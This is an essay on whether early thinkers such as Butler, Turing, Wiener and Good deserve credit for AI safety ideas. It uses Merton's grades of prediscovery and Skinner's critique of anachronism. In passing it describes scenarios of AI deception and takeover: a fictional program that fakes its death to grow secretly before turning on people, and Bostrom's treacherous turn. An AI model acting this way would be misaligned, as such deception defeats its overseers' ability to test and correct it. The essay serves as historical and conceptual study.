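# Crediting early thinkers with the ideas of AI safety: what Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good and others said

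## What is being credited, and to whom

AI safety is the field of research concerned with keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from doing serious harm. Most of its vocabulary dates from this century, but its histories usually begin much earlier, with a few novelists and mathematicians who wrote about machines that people might fail to control. Samuel Butler and Alan Turing get credit for the idea that machines could take over, Norbert Wiener for the idea that a machine could faithfully pursue the wrong goal, and I. J. Good for the idea that machines could improve themselves in a runaway process. Crediting an earlier person with an idea that others named or worked out later is called retrospective attribution. It has some effect on present debate, because a warning attributed to Turing is harder to dismiss as a passing fashion.

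### The people

Seven names recur. Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English novelist who farmed sheep in New Zealand as a young man. A newspaper there printed his first piece on machines in 1863. Alan Turing (1912–1954), an English mathematician, gave the theory of computation its basic model in 1936, broke German naval codes during the Second World War and then worked on some of the first electronic computers. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

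John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked in Princeton, helped create game theory and the modern design of computers, and late in life worked on a theory of self-reproducing machines. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician, worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and later taught in Virginia. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American computer scientist, co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and wrote science fiction. He popularized the word "singularity" for a point beyond which human affairs change too much to predict.

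Six of the seven thinkers worked with computers or on the theory behind them. The exception is Butler, who wrote decades before anyone built an electronic computer.

### The three ideas

People have lost control of an AI system, in the modern sense, when they can no longer correct it or switch it off and have no realistic way of getting that power back. A city that depends on its water pumps has not lost control of them, because its engineers can still stop them. A machine that runs wild for an afternoon until someone cuts the power doesn't meet the definition either. Control can be lost suddenly or over decades, and the machine need not be malicious or conscious. Researchers use the term "control problem" for the question of how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

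Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Researchers have used the word as a name for the problem since about 2014. A failure of alignment is unusual because the system performs very well, but at a goal that its makers did not want or that matches their words but not what they meant. To avoid this, people have to state what they want and then get the system to adopt that goal instead of a similar one that looks the same during training. An author who worried only about the wording of instructions had identified part of the modern problem.

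An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines able to design better machines do so repeatedly. Good coined the phrase in 1965. Whether the process runs away depends on how much each round of redesign adds to the next. Suppose that the first round raises a machine's ability by one unit, and that every unit gained in one round makes possible *k* further units in the next. The total gain is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …. If *k* is one half, the total never passes 2 and progress stalls, even though every machine designed a better one. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. So an author who wrote only that machines would build better machines had not yet described an intelligence explosion, which also requires some reason to think that the gains will not shrink from round to round. Vinge's "singularity" overlaps with this idea, but some authors apply that word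 to machine intelligence and others to technology in general.

None of the three ideas implies either of the others, so crediting a thinker with one does not justify crediting them with the rest. For example, people could lose control of machines that never redesign themselves, and a badly aligned system can be kept safe with an off switch.

### Five claims in one sentence

In an invented example, a pharmacist named Edith Marlow publishes a comic sketch in a county newspaper in 1897. In the sketch, a baker puts medicine in the bread, the whole town eats it every day, and after some years the medicine cures nobody. A century later, a medical textbook opens a chapter with "Edith Marlow foresaw antibiotic resistance". A reader could take that sentence to assert five different things.

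The first is that Marlow meant it. Perhaps she did, or perhaps she was only mocking tonic sellers in the sketch and had no opinion on whether drugs wear out.

The second is that she had the same idea. In her town the medicine stops working because people's bodies grow used to it, whereas in antibiotic resistance the bacteria change, because the drug kills the susceptible ones and leaves the rest to multiply. A doctor who believed Marlow's version might simply raise the dose.

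The third claim is that she was first, which is false if a physician in Lyon published the same idea in 1885. The fourth is that she said it at all, which would be in doubt if the line everyone quotes from her, that each cure teaches its disease, came from a nephew's 1931 memoir and did not appear in the sketch. The fifth is that later people got the idea from her. The bacteriologists who worked out resistance may never have read a county newspaper, and the textbook's author may have found the sketch only by looking for forerunners.

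Crediting an early thinker with an idea in AI safety raises five questions: did the author mean it, is it the same as the later idea, was the author first, did the author say it at all, and did the later field get it from that author?

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence of what an author meant has to come from the genre of the piece, from letters, and from whether the author ever repeated the point in earnest. Deciding whether the old and modern ideas are the same requires comparing the mechanism in the old text with the one in the modern definition, and biography doesn't help. Priority depends on dates. One earlier text is enough to refute a claim to be first, but no amount of searching quite proves it. Whether the author said it depends on the record, which may be first-hand (a text the person wrote or a recording of the person speaking) or second-hand (someone else's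 report). Showing influence requires a trail of citations, acquaintances or known reading.

Evidence that answers one of these five questions does not answer the others. A letter in which Marlow swore that she meant every word would settle only the first. Some of the questions do depend on each other, though. It makes little sense to ask who was first before deciding what counts as the same idea, and if a remark survives only in a nephew's memoir, a close reading of it is partly a reading of the nephew's own wording.

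The most tempting mistake is to infer that one thinker influenced another because their ideas are similar and one came first. Robert K. Merton (1910–2003), an American sociologist who studied how scientists make discoveries and compete for credit, gave the best reason to avoid it. His 1963 paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* opens with the observation that scientists have independently made similar discoveries thousands of times. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 such cases in 1922. If independent discovery is that common, an idea's similarity to an earlier one is weak evidence that it came from there.

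The opposite mistake is to treat missing citations as proof that there was no influence. An idea can become so familiar that people use it without knowing or naming where it came from, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". The historian Jerry Muller, who had Merton on the committee at his dissertation defence in 1984, writes in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that most of his books owe something to one or another of Merton's ideas, sometimes in ways he noticed only in retrospect, which a search of his footnotes would miss.

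Histories of AI safety tend to mix the five claims together. One example is a short history of thought about AI risk on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early talk about the subject took place. The page draws on a longer account by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, but it garbles the title of Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and dates the book a year late. It says Butler "suggested" in 1863 that machines could replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth, and it presents this as the first recorded thought of its kind, which is a claim about priority. It also says that Good coined "intelligence explosion", which is a claim about a word, and that Vinge popularised the concept, which is a claim about its spread and not its origin.

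According to the page, Minsky worried in 1984 that people might struggle to make AI do what they want because they cannot express their true desires. The page also says his ideas "resonate closely" with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's later proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This is a much weaker claim than saying the ideas are the same, and the page does not specify how similar they are.

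The page's boldest claim is that Good "based his work on" von Neumann's speculations about complexity. Its only support for this claim of influence is a pair of dates, 1948 and 1949, which show that von Neumann came earlier but not that Good drew on him. Even proof that the two men knew each other would not establish which ideas passed from one to the other.

Histories also differ on whom they credit. The page does not mention Wiener, though other histories treat him as the founder of the alignment problem. It includes Turing for predicting that machines would converse like people, not for any warning that they would take control.

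### Words, concepts and arguments

Part of the confusion comes from treating a word, a concept and an argument as one thing. "Malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air", and a physician who used the word in 1800 meant a disease caused by marsh vapours, not by a parasite that mosquitoes carry. A word can also come later than the thing it names. William Whewell coined "scientist" in the 1830s, but there were scientists before then.

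A concept is also less than an argument. Someone can imagine machines ruling over people without offering any reason to expect it. An argument has premises, and a reader can check whether they support the conclusion and whether a later author relied on the same ones. AI safety may have taken words, concepts or arguments from the past, if it took anything. It hardly matters that a text from 1960 lacks the word "alignment", because nobody was using the word in that sense, but it would matter a great deal if the text lacked the argument. Two authors who both write "singularity" may share only the word.

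### Merton's scale

In his 1967 essay "On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory", Merton proposed a three-grade scale for judging whether an old idea is close enough to a new one to count as the same. He made the essay the opening chapter of the 1968 edition of his best-known book, as the list of contents in *Social Theory and Social Structure Robert K Merton* (2025) confirms.

A prediscovery is a statement equivalent in substance to a later idea. Henry Cavendish, an English natural philosopher, showed by experiment in the early 1770s that the force between electric charges falls off with the square of the distance, but he never published the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, and it is now called Coulomb's law. James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's papers in 1879, and physicists then learned how much Cavendish had known.

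An anticipation overlaps with the later idea, but its author does not draw the same consequences from it. William Charles Wells, a London physician, described natural selection in a paper to the Royal Society in 1813. He suggested that people whose constitutions best resisted a region's diseases would multiply there while others died off, and that differences in skin colour might have arisen this way. He did not go on to ask where species come from. Charles Darwin, who heard of the paper only after publishing his own theory, acknowledged that Wells had recognised the principle, but added that Wells had applied it only to human races and to certain traits.

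An adumbration is fainter, a vague resemblance with practically none of the later consequences. The Greek philosopher Empedocles, in the fifth century BC, imagined limbs and organs joining at random, with the combinations that worked surviving and the rest perishing. This partly resembles natural selection, but it includes no inheritance of small differences and no gradual change over generations. Darwin saw the principle "shadowed forth" in a passage of Aristotle that sets out this view, and he credited Aristotle with it, although Aristotle had described the view to argue against it. So even a modest claim on behalf of an early thinker can credit the wrong person when the idea survives in someone else's summary.

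The grade depends on what an author did with an idea after having it. Merton opened his essay with a remark by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." On this view, a single striking sentence will seldom earn the top grade. A prediscovery of loss of control would have to include the point that people could not take their power back. A prediscovery of alignment would have to include a machine that does what its instructions require but defeats the purpose behind them. A prediscovery of the intelligence explosion would have to include the loop of redesign and some reason to expect it to run away. Borderline passages require judgement, and two fair readers could place the same passage one grade apart.

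The scale measures only how similar two ideas are. Cavendish gets the top grade although Coulomb took nothing from him, and a satirist who believed none of what he wrote could get it too. Each early figure therefore gets a grade for the idea, and separate answers on whether he meant it, came first, said it, and passed it on.

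## The case for crediting the early figures

The best case for crediting the early thinkers is that the worries that now make up AI safety accumulated one idea at a time over more than a century, rather than coming from any single person, and that each idea can be roughly dated. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), tried to date them in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas from 1863 to 1993. He posted it to LessWrong in March 2012, when he was running the Singularity Institute, a small Californian organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI.

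Muehlhauser included a text only if it contained a significant new idea or argument about AI as a possible catastrophe. He therefore left out forecasts of when AI would arrive and papers on whether machines could think at all, including Turing's famous paper of 1950. When a commenter suggested *The Terminator* (1984), Muehlhauser asked which important new idea the film had contributed. The commenter doubted that it had contributed any and said it was notable for bringing old ideas to a wider public.

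This rule produced thirteen entries by a dozen authors, several of them novelists. Good has three entries, more than anyone else. Each entry has a heading in present-day vocabulary, then a quotation or plot summary, and often a note of later works on the same idea. Butler's heading is "Machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity". An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Two other headings, "perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn", come from *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Muehlhauser cited as forthcoming because it did not come out until 2014.

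The method works best in the entry for 1966, which pairs a novel with a nonfiction argument. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet. The British writer C. Maxwell Cade reached a similar conclusion that year by reasoning about what governments would do. A nation that had paid for a superhuman machine would want its advice on major decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make the advice poor, but leaving it unrestricted would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. A country led this way would soon dominate the others, which would have to hand over control too or submit to a country that had. Cade expected the process to end with one central authority over the whole Earth.

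In his heading, Muehlhauser calls convergence toward a "singleton" likely, using Bostrom's later term for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. The term is new, but little else in the heading is. Cade gave premises that a reader can dispute one at a time. The weakest is probably his assumption that a cleverer government would quickly come to rule the world.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, wrote that working out who first had which idea didn't seem to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that research assistants had done most of the work, and that he had faintly hoped to find a good idea he didn't already know, but hadn't found one. His main reason for tracing the ideas was accuracy. A history that shows how many people took part can reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others independently reach the same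 conclusions about AI.

Muehlhauser meant the timeline to spread credit out. He introduced it by saying that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men" but had changed gradually as they passed from one mind to another. This is slightly at odds with his interest in independent discovery, since people who pick up an idea from others have not discovered it independently. Jones and Cade could have arrived at their ideas independently, or one could have influenced the other. Both were also writing in the middle of a nuclear arms race, which could have led them to similar ideas.

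### Two stories and their modern labels

In his boldest entries, Muehlhauser credits a storyteller with a technical idea. He credits Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) with two such ideas: that human values are complex and fragile, and that machines are liable to perverse instantiation. Values are complex if no short rule captures what people care about, and fragile if leaving out one part can ruin the result even when a machine gets the rest right. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines perverse instantiation as a system achieving its task in an unexpected and bad way.

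Their example comes from Bostrom. Someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

In Muehlhauser's summary of Williamson's story, a race of machines follows a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". To comply, they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. Both labels fit this plot. The machines are following their directive, not malfunctioning or turning against their makers, and lobotomising a man does keep him safe in a narrow sense. The directive includes three things that people might well want from a machine, but it omits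 freedom and has no rule for when obeying people conflicts with guarding them. In one respect the story is a harder case than the paperclips, because Williamson's machines cause a disaster even though their instructions are to look after people, rather than to make something nobody cares much about.

There is also some evidence that the label is more than hindsight, since Minsky found the idea in the same story without the modern vocabulary. In 1984, thirty years before Bostrom's book, he warned that a slight accident of design could lead powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's, and he cited Williamson's robots as an example of machines whose stated purpose was benevolent.

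The plot gives no general reason to expect such failures. The explanation in the timeline, that the directive fails because human values are fragile and complex, is Muehlhauser's own. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi came much closer to stating it in 1974, in a passage that Muehlhauser added in the comments. Versenyi considered Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He argued that the law would not work unless the robot also had almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for people in any conceivable situation. His argument applies to every rule of this kind, including Williamson's directive.

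Muehlhauser cites Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) for the idea of an AI that improves itself and spreads by stealth. He credits John Brunner's earlier novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) with the basic idea of a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Ryan's program is also intelligent. In Muehlhauser's summary, at first it can only learn to break into new computer systems and use them to spread. Later it works out how to make itself more intelligent, and it starts trying to preserve itself and acquire resources. Finally it fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning against people.

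The entry connects this plot to two modern ideas. One is that AI systems with very different purposes would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Burden and colleagues explain this using the work of the researcher Stephen Omohundro, who proposed that a goal-seeking system will try to keep itself running because it cannot achieve any goal if it no longer exists. More resources are also useful for almost any goal. P-1 behaves as this theory predicts, but a novel about one program cannot establish what systems with many different goals would have in common. Ryan could have given P-1 a wish to survive simply because characters in novels usually have one.

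The treacherous turn is a closer match. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, because its makers would shut it down if it misbehaved, and acts against them once they can no longer stop it. P-1 has the same motive and timing, but it fakes its death, so its pursuers believe it is gone. The makers of Bostrom's AI watch it behave well and become more confident that it is safe. This makes AI systems harder to test, because a treacherous system would also behave well in a test. Faking death doesn't raise that problem in the same form. On Merton's scale, Ryan's plot looks like a strong anticipation, if Muehlhauser's summary is fair to the book.

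### The complaint of cherry-picking

On the day the timeline appeared, a commenter called Dmytry accused Muehlhauser of creating a "cherry picked set". He said the list left out the great majority of people even remotely qualified to judge, who were sceptical about runaway self-improvement or about the danger of AI in general. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, when his timeline stops. Dmytry replied that nobody criticised God before theists began to promote the notion. He argued that people do not write rebuttals of an idea until it becomes popular, and before then they express other opinions. Muehlhauser repeated his request for criticism from before 1993. Another commenter urged Dmytry to take the question at face value, since Muehlhauser could act on the complaint only if such literature existed.

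Some did exist. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose program had learned to beat him at checkers, replied to Wiener's warnings around 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Louis Anslow quotes this reply in *The Original AI Doomer* (Pessimists Archive, 2023), an article about the reception of Wiener's ideas. A newspaper reported in a 1960 headline that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. Freethink reproduced the headline when it reprinted Anslow's article as *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Muehlhauser's list has no entry for Wiener either, so its readers had little chance of coming across Samuel's reply.

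Whether the omission matters depends on what the list is for. If it is meant to record when each idea about AI risk first appeared, sceptics don't belong on it. The timeline also isn't limited to pessimists. Its entry for 1988 is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that people should build them quickly anyway, because a more capable civilisation would be better able to survive asteroids and plagues.

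The complaint is much stronger against Muehlhauser's other aim. He hoped the history would help people estimate how often thinkers reach these conclusions independently, which requires knowing how many considered the question and concluded something else. Twelve worried authors would be impressive if only fifteen people had thought hard about intelligent machines, but would mean very little if two thousand had. Asking for published critics doesn't supply that number, because most people who find an idea unconvincing never write about it.

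### Three later lineages

Academic writers have since given shorter versions of this history, usually in a paragraph or two before turning to their own subject. Burden and colleagues give the longest, dividing the field's history into three periods. The first, which lasted until about 2000, was almost entirely speculative. In the second, researchers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom used decision theory to reason about AI systems as agents pursuing goals. The third began around 2014, with more money and more experiments.

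They trace the first period to an old fear that human creations will turn against their makers, found in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in Butler and in Asimov. They write that the alignment problem is "a refinement of these concerns adapted to modern technology". This gives the early figures generous credit, because someone who refines a concern is still working on the same concern. They then discuss Good on the intelligence explosion, von Neumann and Vinge on the singularity, and the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that a superhuman machine might make people redundant. They also say that twentieth-century speculation had a "profound influence" on later thinkers, and that Vinge drew heavily on Good's account.

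Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the early arguments were thin. They quote Turing's admission in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, and his defence of conjecture as a source of useful research. They also note that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. They consider Rees's scepticism reasonable because nobody yet had the theory or evidence to support such grand claims. So they credit the early figures with raising the questions, and later researchers with studying them rigorously.

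The Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) assign the credit in a different order in *TASRA*. They say that fiction writers recognised the risk first, and name Butler and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose robots destroy humanity in *R.U.R.* Warnings from Turing and Wiener followed, and then Good added the danger of rapid self-improvement. Butler, Čapek and Turing share credit for the general warning, while Wiener and Good each get credit for a more specific idea. The rest of the paper is mostly about risks that this tradition neglected, such as an economy of automated companies that no single person designed or controls. Critch and Russell therefore also treat the early figures as representatives of a way of thinking that they want to widen.

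| | Machines taking over | Machines pursuing the wrong goal | Machines improving themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | Butler, 1863 | Williamson, 1947 | Von Neumann as a precursor, 1948–49; Good, 1959 |
| Burden and colleagues | Shelley, Butler and Asimov | A refinement of the same old fear | Good, 1965 |
| Critch and Russell | Butler, 1863, and Čapek, 1920; then Turing, 1951 | Wiener, 1960 | Good, 1966 |

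The accounts agree about Butler and Good, except for the dates they give for Good, but they disagree about who first saw that a machine might pursue the wrong goal. Muehlhauser names a science fiction writer, and Burden and colleagues do not mention Wiener among their early thinkers.

For Russell, Wiener is the central figure. The first chapter of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build an optimising machine, give it an objective and let it run. Its flaw is that a sufficiently intelligent machine with the wrong objective will achieve that objective, at people's expense. Russell says Wiener pointed out this flaw in 1960, in a "prescient but little-known paper", after seeing Samuel's program learn to play checkers better than Samuel did. Russell quotes Wiener's warning that people had better be sure about "the purpose put into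 the machine", and identifies that purpose with the objective in the standard model.

This is the most precise claim of credit in the four accounts. Russell names the paper, the occasion and the sentence, and says which part of the modern theory the sentence corresponds to, so a sceptic can check the claim. He also limits it, noting that people have known for thousands of years that it is dangerous to get exactly what you wish for, and that in stories about three wishes the third is always used to undo the first two. On Russell's account, Wiener's contribution was to see that this old moral applied to a particular way of building machines. Russell's proposed remedy, machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, is his own.

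### What people use the history for

The most common use of this history is to show that the worry is old and that serious people have shared it. Vladimir Nesov, one of Muehlhauser's commenters, suggested that the timeline could show casual readers that relevant publications go back many decades. In *Computer Says Go*, a review of Russell's book for the *Literary Review*, Naughton writes that such questions "go back a long way", at least to Good in 1965, and introduces Good as one of Turing's colleagues. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises Russell's concern on his blog, says that Turing had expressed a similar one decades earlier, and then mentions recent public figures such as Stephen Hawking.

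The fear's pedigree is a good reply to critics who call it a fashion or AI company marketing, but it is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Turing knew a great deal about computation, but he had never seen a machine that could hold a conversation, and his reputation is not evidence of how such a machine would behave.

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper alarms about new technologies to remind people how often such alarms have later looked foolish. It published Anslow's article on Wiener on 3 June 2023, a few days after leading AI scientists and executives had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anslow recounts that Wiener opened a 1959 lecture with Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule, admitted that it had not come true, and said that things were different now because machines had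 advanced so much. The press called him a new, better-educated Samuel Butler. According to the article, Wiener's prophecies then failed as Butler's had, and today's alarmed experts are next in the cycle.

Three days later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a long essay on why AI would save the world. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that he compared the fear of AI to a moral panic. Pessimists Archive's list of endorsements quotes him thanking the site for documenting such panics and adding that the present one is "not even the first for AI". The list also has the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondering whether statements about human extinction will appear on the site once the current alarm dies down. Soon afterwards, a guest writer in the South African Daily Maverick, who had learned of the archive from Andreessen,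 noted that people had feared AI since the 1950s and warned that the panic would probably lead to questionable policy.

The pattern is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it as easily as Andreessen suggests. Suppose an engineer in 1900 warns that a bridge will collapse under forty-ton loads, and for the next sixty years only carts and cars cross it. The bridge's survival is no evidence against the warning, because it has never carried such a load. Wiener's remark about takeover was also conditional. He wrote that the danger would come nearer if machines kept becoming more capable. A reader of Anslow's article made a similar point, commenting that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it would be to build such machines, and that only now were people getting close.

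The archive has a stronger case with another of Wiener's warnings. In 1949 he wrote of factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". That warning did not depend on machines being more intelligent than people, and work was plentiful in the industrial countries for most of the next two decades.

Russell cites Wiener as an ally, and Anslow counts him as a false alarm. Both assume that Wiener was worried about the same problem people are arguing about now. If he meant something else, neither his reputation nor the accuracy of his predictions is very relevant to that problem.

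## The case that the credit is anachronistic

Anachronism means describing a past text using concepts or concerns its author did not have, in a way that changes the text's meaning. Reading a 1959 lecture as a contribution to the AI debates of 2023 risks this. The best-known criticism of the practice is Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). Skinner, a historian of political thought, was criticizing histories of liberty and the state, but much of what he objected to also appears in histories of AI safety.

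### From stray remarks to a doctrine

One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, who finished *The Defender of the Peace* in 1324. Marsilius distinguished the ruler's job of carrying out laws from the people's job of making them. Modern readers see this as the separation of powers, the doctrine that political freedom requires different people to hold these two powers. Scholars then debated whether Marsilius held the doctrine and whether he founded it.

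Skinner thought it meaningless to debate whether Marsilius of Padua held the doctrine of the separation of powers. The doctrine goes back to a reading of Roman history, first proposed about two centuries after Marsilius died, in which the Republic's change into an Empire showed the danger of giving one authority all the power. Marsilius took his distinction between executive and legislative roles from Aristotle's *Politics*, and he wasn't discussing freedom. Even the scholars who denied that he held the doctrine argued from his wording, rather than objecting that he could not have meant to join a debate that did not yet exist.

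In *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, the political scientist Erik Åsard explains how Skinner thought such mistakes come about. A historian starts with a list of doctrines that belong to the subject and expects every great author to have a view on each. If an author made a passing remark that sounds like one of the doctrines, the historian treats it as a statement of that doctrine. If there is no such remark, the historian may criticise the author for leaving a gap. Skinner rejected that criticism because "failing presupposes trying."

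Muehlhauser's timeline of AI risk comes close to the first of these mistakes. For example, its heading for "With Folded Hands" presents a story about overprotective robots as a thesis about the structure of human values. Muehlhauser doesn't blame anyone for gaps, but a history that said Butler had "missed" the alignment problem would be blaming him for one.

Skinner also objected to treating everything an author wrote as one system. John Locke, whom textbooks call a liberal, defended a markedly authoritarian position in his early work, and the label fits, at best, the views he held in his fifties. Good's three entries on Muehlhauser's timeline may be parts of one theory, but a reader can't assume so just because one man wrote them.

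Another fault is valuing a text for what it led to. In the books Skinner surveyed, Marsilius was notable for his "remarkable anticipation" of Machiavelli, and Machiavelli for laying a foundation for Marx. Russell praises Wiener's 1960 paper in a similar way when he calls it "prescient". Wiener may deserve the praise, but it describes his paper by its relation to Russell's theory and doesn't explain what Wiener was trying to do. As Åsard explains, Skinner didn't object to calling Locke the founder of liberalism, as long as nobody supposed that Locke intended to found it.

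Histories like these can make the idea itself the main character. *The Identity of the History of Ideas* (1968), which John Dunn published a year before Skinner's essay, discusses the complaint that the protagonists of such works are "only reified abstractions", with human beings appearing merely as places where the abstractions settle. A history of AI safety can easily take this form, tracing how the idea of an intelligence explosion began to emerge in 1949, was named in 1965 and reached the public in the 1990s, without giving anyone's own reasons for writing about it.

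### What an author could have accepted

Skinner rested his case on the principle that a historian should not say someone meant or did something if that person could never have been brought to accept the description as correct. He allowed that an outsider can sometimes explain a person's behaviour better than the person can, as psychoanalysts claim to, but he ruled out any explanation that depends on categories the person did not have.

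How much this excludes depends on what counts as having a category. When C. Maxwell Cade predicted a single authority over the Earth in 1966, he had never heard of a "singleton", but he had every concept that goes into the word. If someone had explained it to him, he would probably have agreed that he had predicted one. Marsilius, by contrast, could have listened to an explanation of the American constitution and replied that he had been writing about something else. If Cade had to know the word itself, then hardly anyone could state an idea before its name existed, and Skinner would be right simply by definition.

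A practical version of the test is to rewrite the modern description using only concepts the author had, and see whether anything essential is lost. A reader in 1863 would have understood the sentence "People will be unable to take their power back from the machines." But the part of alignment that concerns training depends on the idea of machines that learn from examples, which a Victorian would first need explained, so crediting a Victorian with it would be anachronistic whatever the text said.

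The test could actually have been carried out for some of the seven early figures. Good, Minsky and Vinge all lived into this century, so anyone who doubted a modern description of their views could have asked them. Marsilius, by contrast, had been dead for centuries when scholars began to debate his views on the separation of powers.

Skinner's principle concerns what people did with their words as well as what the words meant. He took this from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying something is also doing something, such as informing, ordering or warning. "The ice is thin" warns a skater, but it only informs someone who asks why the pond is closed. Åsard repeats an example from Skinner, Machiavelli's advice that princes must learn when not to be virtuous. The sentence is easy to understand, but part of its purpose was to attack the moral conventions of other advice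 books for princes, which a reader cannot learn from *The Prince* alone.

Histories of AI safety often say that early figures "warned" people. Warning is one of Austin's speech acts, so this is a claim about what the author was trying to do, and a quotation alone seldom proves it. Skinner also suggested that some classic texts, perhaps including those of Plato and Hobbes, may contain many passages that contemporaries would at once have recognised as jokes. This matters for Butler, who was a satirist, and for Turing, if the historian Bernardo Gonçalves is right that Turing wrote about machines with a good deal of irony.

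### History written to suit the present

Before Skinner, another Cambridge historian, Herbert Butterfield, complained in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) of historians who praise successful revolutions and tell a story which is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". The Whigs were the English party that claimed to stand for Parliament against the Crown. According to an essay by the American Historical Association, Butterfield was criticizing grand narratives about the growth of personal liberty and parliamentary authority.

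Butterfield's best example is Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Later generations read it as an early statement of everyone's liberties. In the chapter "The Underlying Assumption", Butterfield called it "a feudal document in a feudal setting", with implications different from those people had assumed. Much of the charter deals with matters such as the fees that a baron's heir owed the king. Butterfield thought historians should destroy such false analogies, and that anyone who hunts "for the present in the past" invites misunderstandings.

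Histories of AI safety can ratify a present opinion without glorifying the present, which alarms most of the people who write them. A history that begins with Turing and ends with today's researchers makes current fears look like the conclusion of a long argument. Pessimists Archive supports the opposite opinion in a similar way, by presenting a cycle of false alarms. In both cases the historian chose old texts because they resemble something now in dispute, and had little reason to dwell on what Wiener's audience in 1959 thought his lecture was about.

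Butterfield did not always follow his own advice. Jardine (2003) recalls in *Whigs and Stories* that Butterfield, who made "Whig" a term of criticism, also declared in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949) that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything" since the rise of Christianity. That judgment is hard to make without present science in mind. The lapse doesn't refute the complaint, but it suggests that historians find it hard to stop comparing the past with the present.

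### How computing acquired a founder

The history of computing offers a close precedent, because it concerns a young field and one of the same men, Turing. In *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?* (2015), Maarten Bullynck, Edgar Daylight and Liesbeth De Mol asked how he came to be regarded as the field's foremost figure. They drew on records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, held among the computer scientist Saul Gorn's papers at the University of Pennsylvania.

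In August 1965 ACM's programme committee proposed naming an annual lecture after Turing, whose first name the record spells "Allen". The committee included ACM's vice president, Anthony Oettinger, who had known Turing. A year later Lewis Clapp, who chaired the awards committee, had been looking into how other professional societies ran their awards. He wrote that an awards programme would improve ACM's image as a professional society, and that it might be named after an early luminary such as Turing or von Neumann, whose name the record also misspells. The first Turing Award went that year to Alan Perlis, a former president of ACM.

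Perlis, Gorn and their colleague John Carr had wanted since the 1950s to connect programming with modern logic. Turing's 1936 paper suited them because it described an imaginary machine that could carry out any computation given the right instructions. By the end of the 1950s, Carr and Gorn were using it to explain why a job done in hardware could equally be done in software. Programmers had already been doing such jobs in software without help from logic, and Turing was not well known in computing at large. Bullynck and his co-authors suspect that the group preferred him to von Neumann because people associated von Neumann with hardware and with conservative Cold War politics, but they call this speculation.

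The three historians compare Turing with the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In the early nineteenth century the Prussian minister Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wanted mathematics taught as a discipline in its own right, needed an icon for German mathematics and chose Gauss. Late in the century Felix Klein, who was building up the mathematics department at Göttingen and wanted to unite pure and applied work, portrayed Gauss as a man whose theoretical research made his practical studies possible. After digital computers arrived, mathematicians rediscovered Gauss as a great calculator. Each portrait had some basis in Gauss's work and also suited the plans of the people who drew it. The historians conclude that a discipline's officially recognized founders reflect the preferences of whoever is in charge of it, and they recommend keeping several portraits of Turing in mind.

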